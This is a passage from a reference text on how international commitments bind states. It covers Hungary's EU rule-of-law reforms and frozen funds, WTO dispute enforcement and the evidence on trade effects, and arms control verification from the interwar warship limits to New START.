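On 29 May the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, offered Hungary €10 billion in recovery money and €6.4 billion for its poorer regions if it carried out the necessary reforms. Hungary's claim to the recovery money would expire at the end of August. By the autumn Hungary had amended more than 100 laws, according to a government count reported in Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). It had also joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, an EU body that investigates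 fraud against the Union's budget, which Orbán had refused to join.

In July, parliament passed the seventeenth amendment to the constitution. Wahl reports that it immediately removed the president, Tamás Sulyok, and brought back an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which ended four judges' terms on 1 September. It also restored the Constitutional Court's full powers, limited members of parliament to twelve years in office and reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority to change.

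| Money | Amount | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery fund | €10 billion | 126 of 127 conditions met, final decision pending |
| Regional funds suspended in December 2022 | €4.2 billion | Released on 13 October |
| Regional funds frozen over rights and academic freedom | About €2 billion | Still frozen |

Only €4.2 billion of the original €6.3 billion was left to release because Hungary had lost some of the rest and some had gone to other purposes, according to Infostart's *Újabb milliárdok érkeznek Magyarországra az unióból, a diákok is örülhetnek* (2026). The only condition Hungary had not fully met for the recovery money was a report evaluating its tax rules, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary's €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*, so any deduction should be small. Release of the money still frozen depends on asylum rules, academic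 freedom and the law that the Court condemned in April. Hungary had promised to resolve these issues by the end of the year, Antena 3 reported in *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*.

The Article 7 procedure was still open after the European Parliament debated it on 24 November. LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026) reported that a Parliament vote to end it needs a two-thirds majority, or 480 votes if all 719 members vote. Tisza's allies in the European People's Party want to close the case, and right-wing groups that always opposed it will probably agree, but together they have fewer than 400 seats. The Socialists and Greens were more cautious. Members expected a vote in December, although the member responsible for the file had earlier said her report might not be ready until 2027.

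Fidesz politicians say that the EU has a double standard. Kinga Gál, a Fidesz member of the European Parliament, objected to the removal of the president, the changes to the Constitutional Court and what she called retroactive limits on who may stand for election, according to Origo's *Brüsszel megdicsérte a Tisza-kormányt az LMBTQ-jogok kiterjesztése miatt* (2026). She has an obvious interest, but her objection has some merit. Orbán's government also used a retirement age to remove judges, and Tisza changed the constitution with its own votes, just as Fidesz had. Tisza's supporters can reply that it was replacing people whom Fidesz had appointed to obstruct any successor.

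Independent observers were positive but cautious. In their *Assessment regarding the Article 7 procedure and EU fundamental values*, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and other campaign groups welcomed important steps but called them "far from comprehensive". John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele, legal scholars whom Wahl cites, wanted the EU to wait until Hungary was applying its new laws. They thought the Commission had moved too fast in Poland.

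After Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, Donald Tusk became prime minister and promised to restore the courts. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, and in May it closed the Article 7 case. But Tusk's coalition could not override a presidential veto, and presidents allied with Law and Justice blocked much of its legislation. Poland got its money, but two years later it still had many of the same problems with its courts. Hungary had a similar financial incentive and repaired much more in six months, mainly because the Tisza government had the votes to change the constitution and remove the president.

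### What a country would lose by leaving

To measure the effect of EU membership, economists have to estimate how a member would have fared outside the EU. In *20 years of EU membership*, Chupilkin, Koczan and Plekhanov (2025) did this using synthetic controls. For each new member, they built a weighted average of countries outside the EU that resembled it before it joined in economic size, income and growth. For example, if an average with a 60 per cent weight on one country and 40 per cent on another followed Poland's path until 2003, the same average would be used to estimate how Poland would have fared afterwards had it not joined.

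In the ten countries that joined in 2004, average income per person rose from 32 per cent of Germany's in 2003 to 55 per cent in 2023. Their synthetic counterparts gained only 6 percentage points, so joining appears to account for the other 17. Without that gain, the average new member would have reached 38 per cent in 2023, making it almost a third poorer.

Other estimates reviewed by Chupilkin and colleagues also suggest that accession raised incomes, but by varying amounts. Grassi found that income per person in the 2004 group would have been 24 per cent lower in 2019 without accession. Campos and colleagues studied countries that joined between 1973 and 2004 and estimated that not joining would have lowered incomes by an average of about 10 per cent over the first ten years.

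Chupilkin and colleagues warn that these gains are not strictly causal, because the EU did not choose its members at random. Some of the comparison countries are also odd choices. Hungary's synthetic counterpart is based partly on Gulf states and former Soviet republics, whose economies depend much more on oil or suffered different upheavals. The apparent benefit began around 2001, when investors could already see that the countries would join. This timing makes sense if membership attracted factories, but some of the improvement may have come from reforms that would have happened anyway.

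What a country would lose by leaving the EU need not equal what it gained by joining. It would keep its roads and factories, though companies might stop investing in them. The loss would also depend heavily on its access to the EU's market after leaving. Austria, Finland and Sweden, which joined in 1995, did no better than their synthetic counterparts when these included Norway and Switzerland, which have access to the EU's market without being members. When Chupilkin and colleagues excluded such countries, they found a longer-term benefit. A country that kept this access after leaving might therefore lose much less than 17 points, while one that lost access might lose more. Britain's departure, which a later section examines, is the only direct evidence of what a full member loses by leaving.

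These numbers help to explain why Orbán attacked the EU for years but never tried to leave it, and why the threat of losing membership did so little for Hungarian democracy. The government could pack the courts and keep its access to the European market, and until 2022 it also kept nearly all its EU money. The frozen funds were worth about 7 per cent of one year's output, withheld over more than three years, while leaving could cost more than that every year. Most of the benefits of membership gave the government a reason to stay in the Union, whether or not it kept its promises.

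### Two readings of the Hungarian case

One reading is that membership failed to hold Hungary to its commitments. Hungary had promised to remain a democracy, and its government openly broke that promise. The other members took twelve years to impose a serious financial penalty, and for most of that time the EU helped fund Orbán's government. By the time they imposed the penalty, he had won four elections in a row and controlled most of the institutions that might have stopped him.

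The other reading is that membership kept the damage reversible. Hungary still held elections that an opposition could win, and Orbán conceded when he lost. Csaky notes that recovering the frozen money was Tisza's main economic promise, and that voters increasingly treated the election as a referendum on EU membership. Afterwards the new government had a list of reforms, a deadline and a large reward for meeting it. A country outside the Union that removed a similar leader would have needed its own domestic reasons to reform as quickly.

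The evidence that the EU failed to restrain Orbán is stronger for the years before 2022, because it is hard to identify any important change he wanted to make to Hungary's institutions that the EU prevented. The claim that membership helped to remove him is plausible but much less certain. Dobrev sees proof in the timing, since Orbán's system collapsed within four years of the freeze on EU funds. But Hungarians had also lived through very high inflation and a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case, and Magyar was an unusually effective opponent. Poland supports the argument, since Law and Justice also lost power while the EU was withholding money, but many European governments lost elections after prices rose.

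Researchers could test the claim by comparing Hungarian towns that depended heavily on EU-funded projects with similar towns that did not. If the freeze lost Orbán votes, support for Fidesz should have fallen further in the dependent towns. Researchers would have to account for any extra money the government sent to loyal towns that had lost European funds.

If EU money is driving the reforms, Hungary should reform faster where funds are at stake than on the many parts of the Article 7 case where they are not. If the new government is acting mainly on its own convictions, money should make less difference. The evidence so far is mixed. Hungary met almost every condition for the recovery fund, but by September it had not repealed the 2021 law on homosexuality and children, despite the Court's ruling and the money still frozen over it.

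Researchers could in principle apply synthetic controls to democracy scores as well as incomes to estimate how Hungary would have developed outside the Union, but suitable comparison countries are hard to find. Serbia has had a dominant leader for much of the same period, but as a candidate for membership it also responds to the EU. Belarus and the Central Asian states were already dictatorships, so they are poor substitutes for a country that had been one of the region's most successful democracies.

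None of these tests would show whether the repair will last. Tisza says it wants independent courts now, so their survival under Magyar would be little evidence of the effect of membership. Membership would be providing the lock-in expected of accession in 2004 if a later government with two-thirds of the seats wanted to pack the courts again but held back because the Commission could sue within weeks and the other members could suspend EU funds within months.

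## How trade agreements are enforced, and how well they hold

Orbán's government in Hungary defied European courts for years but never gave up its access to the European market. Trade agreements use the loss of such access as the penalty, so a government that shuts out another country's goods can have its own exporters shut out in return. The evidence for lock-in is strongest in trade, which is one of only two fields, along with finance, where Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties consistently worked.

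Some of the conditions that help treaties bind states are easier to meet in trade than in human rights. Customs officers have to collect a tariff, so a government can hardly hide one, though subsidies are harder to spot. A new tariff also takes sales from foreign companies, which press their own governments to respond.

### From complaint to retaliation

WTO members make two main promises about tariffs. Each member promises not to exceed its own tariff ceiling, called a bound rate, on particular products. Each also promises "most-favoured-nation" treatment, which means charging all other members the same tariff, apart from permitted exceptions such as free trade agreements. The WTO cannot fine a member that breaks these promises, so punishment is up to the injured member.

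Only governments can bring a case at the WTO, so a company that has lost sales must first persuade its own government to act. The two governments must then hold talks, and if they have not settled after 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel, usually of three people, to rule. The panel's report takes effect unless all WTO members, including the winner, agree to reject it. Under the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the loser could block a report. Until 2019, either side could appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven members.

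The loser gets a reasonable time to comply, often up to fifteen months. If it does not comply and offers no acceptable compensation, the winner can ask permission to withdraw concessions, usually tariff cuts it had promised the loser. Arbitrators can set the amount, which must match the trade the winner is losing. Retaliation has to end when the breach ends, and it does not make up for earlier losses.

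Suppose Corvia, an invented country, raises its tariff on shoes above its ceiling, and Doran's shoe exports to Corvia fall by 100 million a year. Doran wins its case and raises its tariff on Corvian cheese until cheese imports fall by the same amount. Ignoring tariff revenue, the yearly effects inside Corvia might look like this, in millions.

| Group in Corvia | Shoe tariff alone | After Doran retaliates |
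|---|---|---|
| Shoemakers | +20 | +20 |
| Shoppers | −30 | −30 |
| Cheesemakers | 0 | −25 |

The tariff was already doing Corvia more harm than good, but few shoppers noticed because each lost so little. The cheese exporters lose a lot and know why, so the minister now hears from them as well as from the protected industry. This pressure doesn't require an international police force. Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz (2007), in *Institutions in International Relations*, list it among the reasons why trade rules make backsliding difficult, since a government can no longer please a protected industry without hurting the country's exporters.

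In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on steel. The Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003. The European Union had already drawn up a list of American goods for retaliatory tariffs, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state Bush needed to win in the following year's election. He lifted the steel tariffs in December, more than a year early. American companies that used steel had also been complaining, so the European threat may not have been the only reason. By then the steelmakers had received 21 months of protection, for which the United States was never penalized.

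In December 2015, arbitrators in a dispute over American meat labelling rules allowed Canada and Mexico to impose trade retaliation worth about $1 billion a year. Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork within two weeks.

In the same way, other members can enforce the promises a country makes when it joins. Tang and Wei (2008), in *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, give the example of China's tax rebates for its chipmakers. The United States complained in 2004 that the rebates broke China's terms of entry, and China agreed to end them.

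Retaliation is a weaker threat when it comes from a small country. In 2000 Ecuador won the right to retaliate against the European Union by about $200 million a year in a dispute over bananas, but never used it. Making European goods more expensive would have hurt Ecuador's own companies and shoppers far more than it hurt Europe.

### Whether membership raises trade

If WTO members keep their promises to lower trade barriers, they should trade more with one another than they otherwise would. Rose (2003), in *Do We Really Know that the WTO Increases Trade?*, tested this with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. He added other influences, such as a common language or a colonial past, and found no evidence that members traded more than the model predicted.

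His data covered 178 countries and territories from 1948 to 1999. Before he allowed for size and distance, a pair of members traded about three and a half times as much as a pair of non-members. With the full model, his main estimate of membership's effect on trade was slightly below zero, and the largest of his four benchmark estimates was 16 per cent. Countries also tended to trade more after joining, but no more than the model would have predicted anyway.

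One explanation is that GATT often required little of its members, especially developing countries. NBER's *Does the World Trade Organization Actually Promote World Trade?* reports that Mexico's tariffs averaged 6.4 per cent of imports when it joined in 1986 and 7.1 per cent five years later. Tariffs began to fall substantially only after Mexico joined the North American Free Trade Agreement.

Goldstein and colleagues thought Rose had misclassified many countries. Most colonies of GATT members had the same core trading rights and duties as the members. After independence, many kept these rights for years without formally joining. Rose counted these countries as outsiders, so he was partly comparing formal members with countries that also took part in GATT.

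They corrected this, extended the data to cover 1946 to 2004, and examined how trade within each pair of countries changed over time. Two participants traded about 43 per cent more than two countries outside the system. The effect was at least as large for colonies and newly independent states as for formal members. Selection is therefore a less likely explanation, because the colonial power had usually brought the colony in, whatever the colony's own people thought about trade.

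The advantage shrank from about 136 per cent before the second round of tariff talks ended in 1949 to 24 per cent between the rounds that ended in 1979 and 1994, and to about 11 per cent by 2000. The later estimates are less reliable because few countries remained outside. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* also found that the effects of GATT and the WTO weakened as more countries joined, until they were no longer statistically significant.

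Subramanian and Wei found a much larger average effect, about 120 per cent of additional world trade, but it was uneven. Trade rose most for the industrial countries that had bargained actively over tariffs, and rose more when both partners had opened their markets than when only one had. Rose's result is therefore a poor guide to what happens when members actually cut their barriers.

### Easy and demanding entry

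Countries have joined the trade system on very different terms. Until the end of 1994, a former colony of a GATT member could join with little more than a notification and without promising any reform. Other applicants had to negotiate with the existing members, who could refuse them. For countries that joined the WTO between 1995 and 2001, the median time from application to entry was 71 months. Applicants had to lower tariffs, and often had to end state monopolies, drop price controls or publish their rules as well.

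Allee and Scalera (2012), in *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, sorted members into early, automatic and rigorous entrants. They collected data on how long each negotiation took, how many rounds of questions the applicant faced and what it promised on tariffs and other barriers. Using data from 1950 to 2006, they found that countries that liberalised most to join had the largest increases in trade, particularly in the first years of membership. Countries that did little or nothing to join gained no trade from membership.

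Tang and Wei asked whether joining on demanding terms also led to faster growth and more investment. Using data from 1981 to 2003, they compared developing countries that joined between 1990 and 2001 with other developing countries, controlling for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes in each year.

| After joining | Negotiated entry | Automatic entry |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that grew faster than before | 18 of 25 | 8 of 17 |
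| Countries that invested a larger share of output | 13 of 22 | 6 of 16 |
| Change in the investment share in the third year | Up about 18% | Up about 3%, not statistically significant |

With so few countries, the counts prove little, but the regressions also showed clear growth effects only for negotiated entry. Growth rose for about five years, which left these economies about 20 per cent larger than they would otherwise have been.

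Countries that set out to open their economies might both apply for membership and grow faster. To separate the effect of joining from the effect of opening up, Tang and Wei used the long wait between application and entry. Growth picked up in the two to four years after a country applied, faded, and then rose again around the time it joined. They argue that applicants had little control over when they joined. Mexico was the last country to settle terms with China, for example, so China could not simply choose to join during a boom. The result also held after a statistical correction for selection.

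This is good evidence that something about entry mattered, but other changes may have contributed. Fourteen of the 25 countries that negotiated their entry were moving away from central planning, and many had also signed agreements with the European Union. When Tang and Wei looked at the remaining countries separately, the rise in growth was clear only for the first two years.

In *Committing to Grow*, Brotto, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) studied 150 economies and 36 WTO accessions. They tracked each applicant's reforms using the timing of meetings and the questions that existing members asked. Applicants that made deeper commitments grew on average 1.5 percentage points a year faster during the negotiations than they otherwise would have, and they continued to grow faster than others after joining.

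The studies of entry thus all find that the depth of reform matters more than membership itself. Goldstein and colleagues' findings on colonies are a partial exception, since countries that had negotiated little for themselves still gained. They explain this partly by these countries' access to other participants' markets, which was most valuable when outsiders still faced high barriers.

However, much of the growth benefit comes while countries are still negotiating, which makes it weaker evidence of lock-in. The reforms themselves may be responsible for that growth, and the prospect of entry may have been the main motive for reform, as it was in the EU's candidate countries. Tang and Wei wanted to measure how closely members kept their promises after joining but found no suitable data. Their clearest hint of lock-in is that commitments raised growth more in countries with weak law and regulation,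 where investors had most reason to fear a reversal. But those countries also had the most to reform, which could explain the larger gains.

### A court without judges

The Appellate Body needs three judges to hear a case, and any WTO member can block an appointment. The United States did so repeatedly, complaining that the judges had created obligations its government never accepted. Two judges' terms ended in December 2019, leaving only one, and the Appellate Body has lacked a quorum since.

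A member that loses before a panel can still appeal. Since nobody can hear the appeal, the panel's ruling never takes effect and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Indonesia appealed in this way in December 2022, after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore. The European Union, which brought the case, had changed its law the year before so it could retaliate in such situations without the WTO's permission.

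As a partial replacement, a group of other governments that includes the European Union, China, Canada and Brazil agreed in 2020 to send appeals among its members to arbitrators. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025. The United States, India and Indonesia have not joined, so the arrangement works mainly between governments that were already willing to accept a ruling.

Governments can also claim that national security excuses a tariff. GATT allows a member to take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in wartime or another emergency in international relations. If each government could decide for itself what counts as an emergency, it could use this exception to avoid its other commitments. In 2019 a panel held that it could review such claims, although it accepted Russia's defence of its restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. In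 December 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that security justified the steel and aluminium tariffs of 2018. The United States replied that its security was not for the WTO to judge and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case.

### American tariffs since 2025

In early 2025 President Donald Trump announced tariffs on Canada and Mexico, although he had signed a trade agreement with both during his first term. Within days of imposing them, he exempted goods that met that agreement's rules. In April he announced a tariff of at least 10 per cent on most imports, with higher rates for many countries. These tariffs exceeded the ceilings the United States had agreed to on many products, and charging members different rates broke the most-favoured-nation rule. They would be lawful only under an exception such as the one for security. China, Canada and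 Brazil filed complaints, but if any of them won, the United States could appeal, and nobody was able to hear the appeal.

Most governments chose to bargain. The European Union (EU) prepared to retaliate against about €93 billion of American exports, then suspended the plan. In July 2025 it accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most of its exports to the United States and promised to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods. The EU also had reason to worry about losing American military support. Canada retaliated but withdrew many of its counter-tariffs that September.

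A very large economy can break trade rules with little economic loss because it depends less on each trading partner than the partner depends on it. Canada's goods exports to the United States are worth almost a fifth of its yearly output, while American goods exports to Canada are worth about 1 per cent of American output. If the two countries blocked $10 billion of each other's exports, the loss would equal about 0.45 per cent of Canada's output and 0.03 per cent of America's. Under the WTO's rule that retaliation must match the lost trade, these count as equal punishments.

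Many small countries could inflict a large loss by retaliating together, but each would do better to let the others retaliate while it negotiated a lower tariff for itself. A rich government can also compensate the exporters who are supposed to oppose its tariffs. In the Corvian example, this would mean compensating the cheesemakers so that they stopped opposing the shoe tariff. The Trump administration announced $28 billion in aid for farmers during the trade war of 2018 and 2019, and another $12 billion in December 2025.

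China was large enough to respond on its own. By mid-April 2025 the United States had raised its new tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent. China had raised its own on American goods to 125 per cent and restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets. In May both governments cut their tariffs sharply. China's threat was effective and did not depend on a WTO ruling, but a country without similar leverage over American industry could not have done the same.

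The strongest legal check on the tariffs came from inside the United States. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of them did not authorise them. The judges were interpreting an American statute, not enforcing a trade agreement. Trump responded by announcing a temporary worldwide tariff under another law.

Other members mostly kept their tariff promises to one another. The WTO estimated in 2025 that 72 per cent of world trade in goods still took place on most-favoured-nation terms, down from about 80 per cent before the new American tariffs. When the European Commission proposed a 50 per cent tariff on steel imports above a quota that October, it planned to renegotiate the EU's tariff ceilings under WTO rules rather than ignore them.

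A government can keep these promises and still make its markets less open. In December 2025 Mexico's Congress approved tariffs of up to 50 per cent on many goods from countries with which it had no trade agreement, including China. Mexican officials said the new rates stayed within the country's WTO ceilings. Many developing countries have ceilings far above the tariffs they normally charge, so a later government can reverse much of their liberalisation without breaking a promise.

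## Arms control agreements between rivals

Arms control agreements are harder to enforce through retaliation than trade agreements. A country that loses sales to an unlawful tariff can tax the violator's goods until the dispute ends. But a state that secretly builds a banned weapon may gain an advantage that outlasts any penalty, and the strongest military powers are the hardest to punish. The most obvious reply for a violator's rivals is to build the weapon too, which is the outcome they signed the treaty to avoid.

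### The transparency problem

If two rivals each build a hundred missiles, neither may end up stronger than the other, and both would have saved money by agreeing not to build them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, only partly explains why states seldom make such agreements, because a state that intends to comply could invite its rival to inspect.

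Arms inspectors may learn more than they came to check. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show them how to attack it.

1. Without a deal, one state arms and the other responds by arming too, imposing sanctions or attacking. Both pay for this.
2. A deal saves those costs, so the state that holds back can receive something in return, such as better terms in a dispute.
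3. It will hold back only if its rival is likely enough to catch it cheating.
4. If spies and satellites can do this, the two sides can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the state must let inspectors in.
5. Inspections may teach the rival so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal.
6. If the inspections needed to catch cheating are more intrusive than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

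Coe and Vaynman turn this into a model. In slightly simplified notation, secret arming does not pay if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where:

- δ is the weight on the next period, as in the earlier model;
- λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon;
- τ is the chance that the rival detects work that has not yet succeeded;
- S is what the two sides save by having a deal, and so the largest reward the cheater could lose;
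- G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if its rival had caught and punished it;
- k is the cost of the work.

In an example with invented numbers, δ = 0.99, S = 5, G = 50 and k = 1. If λ is 0.1, the rival must detect at least 78 per cent of attempts to build the weapon. If the weapon takes about twice as long to build, so that λ is 0.05, detecting 26 per cent is enough. Satellites that detect 40 per cent of attempts would therefore be enough for the slower weapon but not the faster one. Scheduled visits that detect 85 per cent would be enough for both, unless they would also reveal information that could help the rival win a war.

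Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond whether a state was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapon. This seems to contradict the simple model earlier in this reference, in which better inspection could not stop a government that gained enough from breach. But that model fixed the gain from breach in advance. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a rival that sees work on the weapon begin can respond as it would have done without a treaty, so the cheater gains little, provided the rival is willing to respond.

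### Iraq, battleships and satellites

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Almost all the obstructed visits involved the palaces or that office, and in captured recordings his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide.

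Coe and Vaynman conclude that if Iraq had not feared that inspections would be used for spying, it would have accepted them in full and there would have been no war in 2003. They make a good case that this fear explains why Iraq obstructed the inspectors. Their claim about the war is more doubtful, because Iraq planned to resume its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and some people in Washington wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found.

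Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to agree on limits for aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them without inspectors. Aircraft and armies were harder to count because an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers, and trained reservists looked like other civilians. Inspections had worked in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept them at home. In 1932 the Admiralty admitted that some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. If France found out, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The limits on warships held until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon them.

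Satellites later allowed each side to monitor the other's missile silos, as spies had monitored shipyards. American and Soviet talks on freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972, without inspections, after both countries had learned to photograph each other's territory from space.

These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can say it is worried about spies. Their theory also tries to explain whether rivals sign an agreement rather than how long they keep it, though it implies that a deal can fail later if the weapon becomes easier to hide or the inspected state starts to expect an attack.

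### Evidence on the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits them to pursue disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea is a possible exception, because American intelligence agencies thought in the 1990s that it might already have made one or two bombs.

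Even perfect compliance with a treaty could result from which states chose to join it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three kinds of member. Some countries never wanted the bomb and joined without changing their plans. Some wanted it but gave in to pressure and rewards. In others, leaders who did not want the bomb ratified the treaty, and later leaders who did want it found leaving too risky because expelling the inspectors would have revealed their plans. Only the last group shows lock-in. All three have reason to claim they never wanted the bomb, so researchers cannot easily tell them apart.

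Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six linked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear link. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to correct for selection by matching. As in Lupu's work on human rights treaties, they accounted for each state's estimated probability of ratifying, here to capture how much its government wanted nuclear weapons. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member.

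The effect is large, and hidden differences between the two groups would have to be substantial to reverse it. But governments have a strong reason to hide the difference that matters most, their desire for nuclear weapons. There have also been few weapons programmes, and historians disagree about when some of them started and stopped, so reclassifying a few cases can change the results.

Another objection is that the United States, more than the treaty, kept countries from building nuclear weapons. It promised to defend many of the countries that might otherwise have built them, and it could threaten to withdraw that protection. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while it was working towards a bomb, and gave up the effort after American pressure. Taiwan joined in 1970, and the United States twice made it stop suspicious work. Nicholas Miller argues in *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) that the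 threat of American sanctions also discouraged countries that depended on the United States from starting programmes. Iraq, Libya and North Korea, which had no American protection to lose, all pursued weapons while they were members.

This objection weakens the claim that the treaty restrained states by itself, but American power also worked partly through the treaty, which gave Washington a promise to cite and inspectors' findings to use. Membership can also be informative even if it restrains nobody. Kaplow (2015) argues that several institutions that merely screen their members can together show what a state intends, and that this can influence how others treat it. The evidence supports an effect from the treaty, its inspections and American power together, but nobody has convincingly measured the treaty's share.

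### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. It secretly expanded its weapons programme in the 1970s, partly through institutes that appeared to do civilian research, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than sixty people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected a leak but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. They pressed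 Moscow privately, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, but the Soviet Union never faced a formal penalty.

*Our WMD treaties are working* lists the Biological Weapons Convention among the agreements that have helped to curb the spread and use of weapons of mass destruction. The convention may have restrained other members, but the United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so its later restraint is weak evidence that the treaty had an effect.

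From 1995 the members negotiated over adding inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose its defensive research and its companies' secrets without reliably catching cheats. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, which is especially severe here because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit weapons without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Checking AI development would raise similar difficulties, which a later section discusses.

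### North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors begin work until 1992. Within months they found that it had probably produced more plutonium, a material for bombs, than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two more sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the treaty. A member can leave on three months' notice if it states what extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice period ended.

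The United States considered bombing North Korea's main reactor in 1994 but feared a war that could devastate Seoul, so it negotiated instead. North Korea agreed to shut down its plutonium facilities under inspection in return for fuel oil and the promise of two modern reactors. The shutdown lasted eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on enriched uranium, another route to a bomb, and the fuel deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. It claimed that it owed only the one day of notice remaining from its 1993 announcement that it would withdraw.

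North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions and later tightened them, but North Korea kept its weapons. Its leaders saw the bomb as protection against attack or overthrow, and no penalty short of war would have been worse for them than either.

### Intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not reliably count them. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any place and any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their most secret factories either.

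The United States and the Soviet Union solved the problem with better-designed inspections. The United States proposed continuous checks at a single missile factory, using a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving it without revealing details of the others. Soviet leaders also came to see inspections as less dangerous, because they concluded that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. Exposing these would be embarrassing but would hardly affect the balance of power. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and Jane Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that the uncertainty created by such leadership changes can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network (2026).

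The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by 1991, and inspections continued until 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and later dated the first tests to 2008. Russia denied this and made its own accusations about American missile defences in Europe. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. The United States had another motive for leaving, because China had never joined and was building large numbers of the missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having.

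The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argues that the United States tends not to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The six years between the first alleged tests and the public accusation give this some support, although the United States probably spent part of that time establishing what the missile was.

### New START and its expiry

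New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged data and inspected each other's bases. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, and in early 2021 the Biden administration agreed to the full five without conditions. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that some experts had wanted a shorter extension, tied to talks on Russian weapons that the treaty did not cover.

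On-site inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, saying he could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its NATO allies were supporting Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding data of its own. In a report covering 2024, the State Department judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times, but it could not be sure without inspections.

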